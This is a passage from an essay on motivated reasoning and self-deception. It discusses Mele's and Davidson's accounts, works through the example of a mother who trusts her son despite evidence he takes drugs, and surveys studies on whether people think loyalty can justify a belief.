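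Feedback does limit how far the managers' beliefs stray from their actual performance. Their predictions correlated with their later results at 0.47, and the ranks they recalled correlated with their real ranks at 0.71. A manager near the bottom might remember being in the middle, but few remembered being at the top. Feedback did not reduce the remaining error over time, even though the firm repeated it every quarter and paid people according to it.

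Gödker and colleagues suggest that reminders would help investors more than general information about markets. That fits the finding that memories became more flattering over a week, and Zimmermann's finding that people remembered bad news longer when they knew they would need it. A firm could test the idea cheaply by showing managers their last eight rankings just before asking them to predict the next.

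Scientists have a written record, so forgetting is less of a problem for them. But their feedback comes mostly from other scientists, who have theories and preferences of their own, and a researcher can often find a respectable reason to doubt an unwelcome reanalysis.

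## Self-deception and whether a motivated belief can be justified

We would ordinarily say that the store managers who remembered poor rankings as good ones had fooled themselves, but philosophers have found it hard to explain how anyone could do that. Someone who fools another person usually knows the truth and plans to hide it. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two puzzles that arise if self-deception works the same way. The static puzzle is that one person would have to believe something, as the deceiver, and disbelieve it, as the deceived. The dynamic puzzle is that a plan to deceive oneself ought to fail, because the victim knows about it.

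A person might still deceive herself through a slow plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of her crimes and forges a diary, expecting to forget that she did so. When investigators question her a year later, she relies on the diary and sincerely believes that she is innocent. She never believes in her guilt and her innocence at the same time. But self-deception usually seems quicker. An author, for example, can decide that a rejected article is excellent while he is still reading the referees' accurate criticisms.

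### Davidson and Mele

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that people deceive themselves on purpose. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, he called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", meaning that only an otherwise rational creature can be irrational. On his account, a person believes an unwelcome truth, and this belief moves her to bring about the opposite one. She can hold both because believing that a man is guilty and believing that he is innocent is different from believing that he is both. A boundary in her mind stops her from putting the two beliefs together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this division relatively modest, because other philosophers have treated the deceiving part of the mind as almost a separate agent, with its own beliefs and intentions.

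Mele rejects the comparison that creates the puzzles. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing them to believe something false. He once deceived his daughter without meaning to, by telling her that her schoolbooks were on his desk when he wrongly believed they were. In his view, a person deceives herself if a wish biases how she treats the evidence, she comes to hold a false belief as a result, and the evidence she has points the other way.

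Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, explains the bias by drawing on psychologists' work on how people test everyday hypotheses. People mainly try to avoid the errors that would be worst for them. The worse it would be to believe something falsely, the more confidence they need before they believe it. Their wishes help determine how bad each error would be.

### A mother who trusts her son

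Suppose a mother finds pills in her son's room. His school says he has been missing classes, and a neighbour has seen him with a drug dealer. This evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that he takes drugs. He says he is keeping the pills for a friend, and she believes him.

On Davidson's account, a mother who deceives herself about her son's drug use believes that he takes drugs, finds this unbearable, and brings herself to believe the opposite. That would explain why she avoids his room and changes the subject when the neighbour calls, since she seems to know what she would find out. But the account requires a hidden belief, a hidden intention and a boundary in her mind that happens to form where she needs it.

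Mele needs only a difference in costs. As a simplification, suppose that people choose the belief with the lower expected cost of error. They will then believe that the boy takes drugs if their confidence exceeds

cost of wrongly suspecting him / (cost of wrongly suspecting him + cost of wrongly trusting him)

| Person | Cost of wrongly suspecting him | Cost of wrongly trusting him | Confidence needed |
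|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Mother | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Mother, after hearing that similar pills have killed a boy | 9 | 27 | 25% |

With the evidence at 80 per cent, the neighbour believes that the boy takes drugs, but the mother does not believe it. After she hears about the death, she would believe it on much weaker evidence, although she wants him to be innocent as much as ever. This is Mele's answer to an objection by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who asked why strong wishes bias people only some of the time. It also covers what Mele calls twisted self-deception, in which people believe something they want to be false. A jealous husband may think his wife unfaithful on thin evidence because being fooled by her seems worse to him than suspecting her wrongly.

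A mother who admits an 80 per cent chance that her suspicion of her son is right, but gives him the benefit of the doubt, has set a high threshold for belief without deceiving herself. Mele argues that what she stands to lose from a mistake also affects how she handles the evidence. She may dwell on memories of her son's honesty, put the missed classes down to boredom, and ask only people who like him. Her own estimate then falls. People make such errors even when they have no stake in the answer, so a wish can trigger them without any intention to deceive oneself.

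Mele can also explain why she avoids the room, because she may suspect the truth without believing it. A harder case for him is a mother who insists that her son is clean while secretly booking him a place at a clinic. His critics say she plainly knows he isn't. Some of his defenders reply that, if so, she is avoiding the truth rather than deceiving herself. The dispute is then partly about which cases count as self-deception.

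George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tried to demonstrate the double belief in a 1984 experiment. People held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told some that lasting longer on a second attempt would indicate a healthy heart, and others that giving up sooner would. People's times tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied having tried to change them. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these people also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele (1997) replies in *Real self-deception* that wanting a healthy heart, and knowing what would indicate one, is enough to explain the shift. A theory like von Hippel and Trivers's doesn't require a hidden true belief either, and such a belief might itself give a liar away. Mele's account therefore seems better for ordinary cases, though it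 does not show that a mind never divides as Davidson thought.

### From a motive to lower confidence

Suppose that the mother reads about motivated reasoning and realises that her wish helped to produce her belief. The argument that she should now be less confident goes as follows:

1. Her wish that her son should be innocent has no bearing on whether he is.
2. The wish influenced her belief. Without it, she would probably have judged the same evidence differently.
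3. She would therefore have been likely to believe in his innocence even if he were guilty.
4. Learning this gives her a reason to think that her belief may be false.
5. Someone with a good reason of this kind should lower her confidence to match.

The last step follows a principle from the philosopher Katia Vavova, which *Skepticism Motivated* (Carter and McKenna, 2020) discusses. The reason has to be independent, meaning that it doesn't rest on the evidence in dispute.

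How far the mother should lower her confidence in her son's innocence depends on how much her wish affected her judgement. We can treat her verdict as a test result. Suppose an impartial person would judge 90 per cent of innocent boys and 20 per cent of guilty boys to be innocent. That person's verdict of innocence has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises the probability of innocence from 50 to 82 per cent. If the mother would also judge an innocent son innocent 90 per cent of the time, but would judge a guilty son innocent 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises to 60 per cent. If she would think him innocent whatever he had done, the probability should stay at 50 per cent, and not fall lower, because her wish is not evidence that he is guilty.

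Philosophers disagree about which influences discredit a belief. A woman might believe in germs only because she grew up in a country with good schools. Where she grew up has no bearing on whether germs exist, but it gave her good evidence that they do. A wish by itself supplies no such evidence. Carter and McKenna count Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures among the philosophers who think irrelevant influences can be a problem for a belief. Avnur and Scott-Kakures's *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015) focuses on influences they call "debunkers". Other philosophers doubt that irrelevant influences do much to undermine a belief.

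### When a wish leads to better evidence

The mother's wish might also lead her to examine the case against her son more closely than the neighbour would, and to learn that his cousin slept in the room the week before she found the pills. That is real evidence, whatever made her look for it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues similarly in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that people who examine unwelcome evidence more closely can end up with reasonable beliefs, because they are responding to all the evidence they have. Yim, in *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*, objects that an initial bias may have made that evidence lopsided, and responding reasonably to lopsided evidence does not make the way they gathered it reasonable.

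Kelly's defence is weaker for someone who knows how she searched. Suppose the mother has ten reports against her son and ten in his favour, all seemingly of equal weight, but four on each side would prove worthless if checked closely. If she checks only the reports against him, six remain on that side and ten on the other. She is right about every flaw she found. But once she realises that she checked only one side, she should expect about four of the favourable reports to fail too, which makes the sides equal again.

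Yim also cites Jon Ellis's *Motivated reasoning and the ethics of belief* (2022), which defines motivated reasoning as reasoning guided by a goal other than truth, consistency or another aim of inquiry. Yim infers that motivated responses to evidence are irrational. That seems too quick, because a mother guided by love may still reach the conclusion that the evidence supports. The definition leaves open whether she would then be justified in believing that conclusion.

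### True beliefs held for the wrong reason

Carter and McKenna argue that a person may not be justified in a belief even when she has good reasons for it. Their example is Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She dismisses three good pieces of evidence when an Italian presents them, then accepts the same three from a Frenchman. Her belief may be true, but she accepts the evidence because of the presenter's nationality, which is irrelevant to its quality. Carter and McKenna make the same argument about Tim, an imaginary student who accepts sound climate science only because everyone around him approves of it.

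One defence of Tim is that it is usually sensible to trust the people around you. Carter and McKenna answer that it is sensible if those people are likely to be right, but not merely because they share your values. They cite figures from Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011). Among Americans on the left, 68 per cent knew that most scientists think humans are causing global warming, compared with 12 per cent on the right. But only 20 per cent on the left knew that most scientists think there are safe ways to bury nuclear waste, compared with 37 per cent on the right. Following your own side can therefore lead you to the right answer on one subject and the wrong answer on another.

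Diane, another imaginary student, accepts climate science because the evidence persuades her. Then she reads the research on motivated reasoning, learns that people are poor judges of why they believe things, and cannot rule out that she is like Tim. On some theories of knowledge, if she takes this possibility seriously, she can no longer rightly say that she knows. If so, reading about motivated reasoning could undermine many well-founded beliefs. Carter and McKenna present this as a threat, not an established conclusion, and they admit that real people's reasons are more complicated than Tim's or Diane's.

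If the bias is usually small, it does not justify broad scepticism. In Thaler's study, partisans trusted welcome news about 9 percentage points more than unwelcome news. If Diane is 90 per cent sure of something and suspects an error of that size, she should perhaps lower her confidence to 80 or 85 per cent, which is far from giving up the belief.

### Finding a motive in one person

The second step of the argument also requires knowing whether a wish affected a particular person, which is hard to establish. Suppose a coin toss decides who is given a reason to want a claim to be true, and 60 of 100 people with that reason accept the claim, compared with 50 of 100 without it. If the wish never makes anyone less willing to accept the claim, it changed the minds of 10 of the 60, and the other 50 would have accepted it anyway. Nobody can tell which people those 10 are, so each of the 60 has a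 one-in-six chance of being among them.

Introspection does not help much. Yim cites the psychologist Emily Pronin's conclusion that a bias can operate without leaving any conscious trace, so failing to notice one is weak evidence of impartiality. The mother could ask herself whether she would believe the same story from the neighbour's son, but she knows her own son better, so she would have reason to answer differently even if she had no wish to believe him. This is the problem of observational equivalence again, with no second group to compare her with.

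Yim argues that this makes it incoherent to blame a disagreement on an opponent's motives, at least if people also depend on one another for knowledge of facts. Yim reasons that someone who admits he may be the biased one has no firm ground for thinking he is right, and so has no disagreement to explain. This goes too far, because he can think it 70 per cent likely that he is right and still disagree. But he should be slower to diagnose bias in the other person than if he could inspect his own.

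### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Even if we knew for certain that a belief was motivated, that would not settle whether it was justified. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, the philosopher Josh May admits that he scrutinized research on disgust partly because it supported his opponents. His motive does not affect whether the flaws he found are real, and other people can check them.

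Motives matter more when people have to rely on someone's word. If the mother tells a friend only that her son is innocent, the friend should consider how likely she would be to say so if he were guilty. If she says the cousin slept in the room, the friend can ask the cousin. The mother's motive is then mainly a reason to wonder what she has left out. The neighbour may have a motive too, such as an old quarrel with the family, and someone who looks for motives only on the mother's side is also examining the evidence unevenly.

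The same applies to a person's own beliefs. Finding a motive gives the mother reason to be somewhat less sure and to look again at the evidence she accepted too easily, but no reason to switch to the opposite belief. If she condemned her son to prove she was impartial, her judgement would still be motivated by a wish, though a different one.

### Whether people think that only evidence should count

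So far the argument has assumed that she ought to believe what the evidence supports. The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Others, such as Sarah Stroud (2006), think friends owe each other the benefit of the doubt, and a mother might owe it too. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, tested which view ordinary people hold.

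In their first study, 839 Americans each read one of six stories. In one, police find cocaine in John's college room, and John asks his old friend Adam to trust him. Adam then learns that John has no room-mate and has been seen with drug dealers. Participants estimated what chance of innocence an impartial artificial intelligence would give John if it knew everything Adam knew. They marked the range of estimates that the evidence allowed, and then said what Adam ought to believe.

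Across the six stories, participants on average judged that the most accurate estimate of the welcome possibility was 31 per cent, but thought the character ought to put it at 41 per cent. Fifty-three per cent recommended more optimism than they thought accurate, and about 17 per cent recommended a belief outside the range they had just said the evidence allowed. The gap was largest for a newly married man who learns that 70 per cent of marriages like his end in divorce (49 per cent judged accurate, 68 per cent recommended). The gap was only 5 points for Adam, but his case is informative because trusting John cannot change what John did, whereas optimism might help a marriage. There was no gap in a story about guessing from a woman's sex whether she was a surgeon.

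The second study, with 1,021 people, compared Adam with Jasmine, who had drifted apart from John. Adam told her everything he knew. Both decided that John was innocent, Adam out of loyalty and Jasmine because she disliked thinking that anyone used drugs. Across four such stories, participants rated the loyal person's belief as more justified and permissible than the other person's (5.02 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). They were also more inclined to say that the loyal person had enough evidence, although both had the same evidence. When both characters followed the evidence instead, participants judged the loyal one slightly less justified (5.04 against 5.30).

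Some participants may have meant only that Adam should stand by his friend, whatever he privately thought. On average, people still rated beliefs that followed the evidence as better justified than optimistic ones (5.17 against 4.68), and popular approval cannot show that Clifford was wrong in any case.

People's views on whether a motivated belief can be justified bear on why they reason in a motivated way. Kunda thought that motivated reasoners need an illusion of objectivity, but people who approve of letting loyalty shape a belief have less need for that illusion. Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, found that people who approved of letting social and emotional goals guide their beliefs showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved showed no sign of one. But when Jettinghoff gave people a moral motive, even those who said that only evidence should count were more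 willing to treat an anecdote as evidence if it supported the conclusion they preferred.
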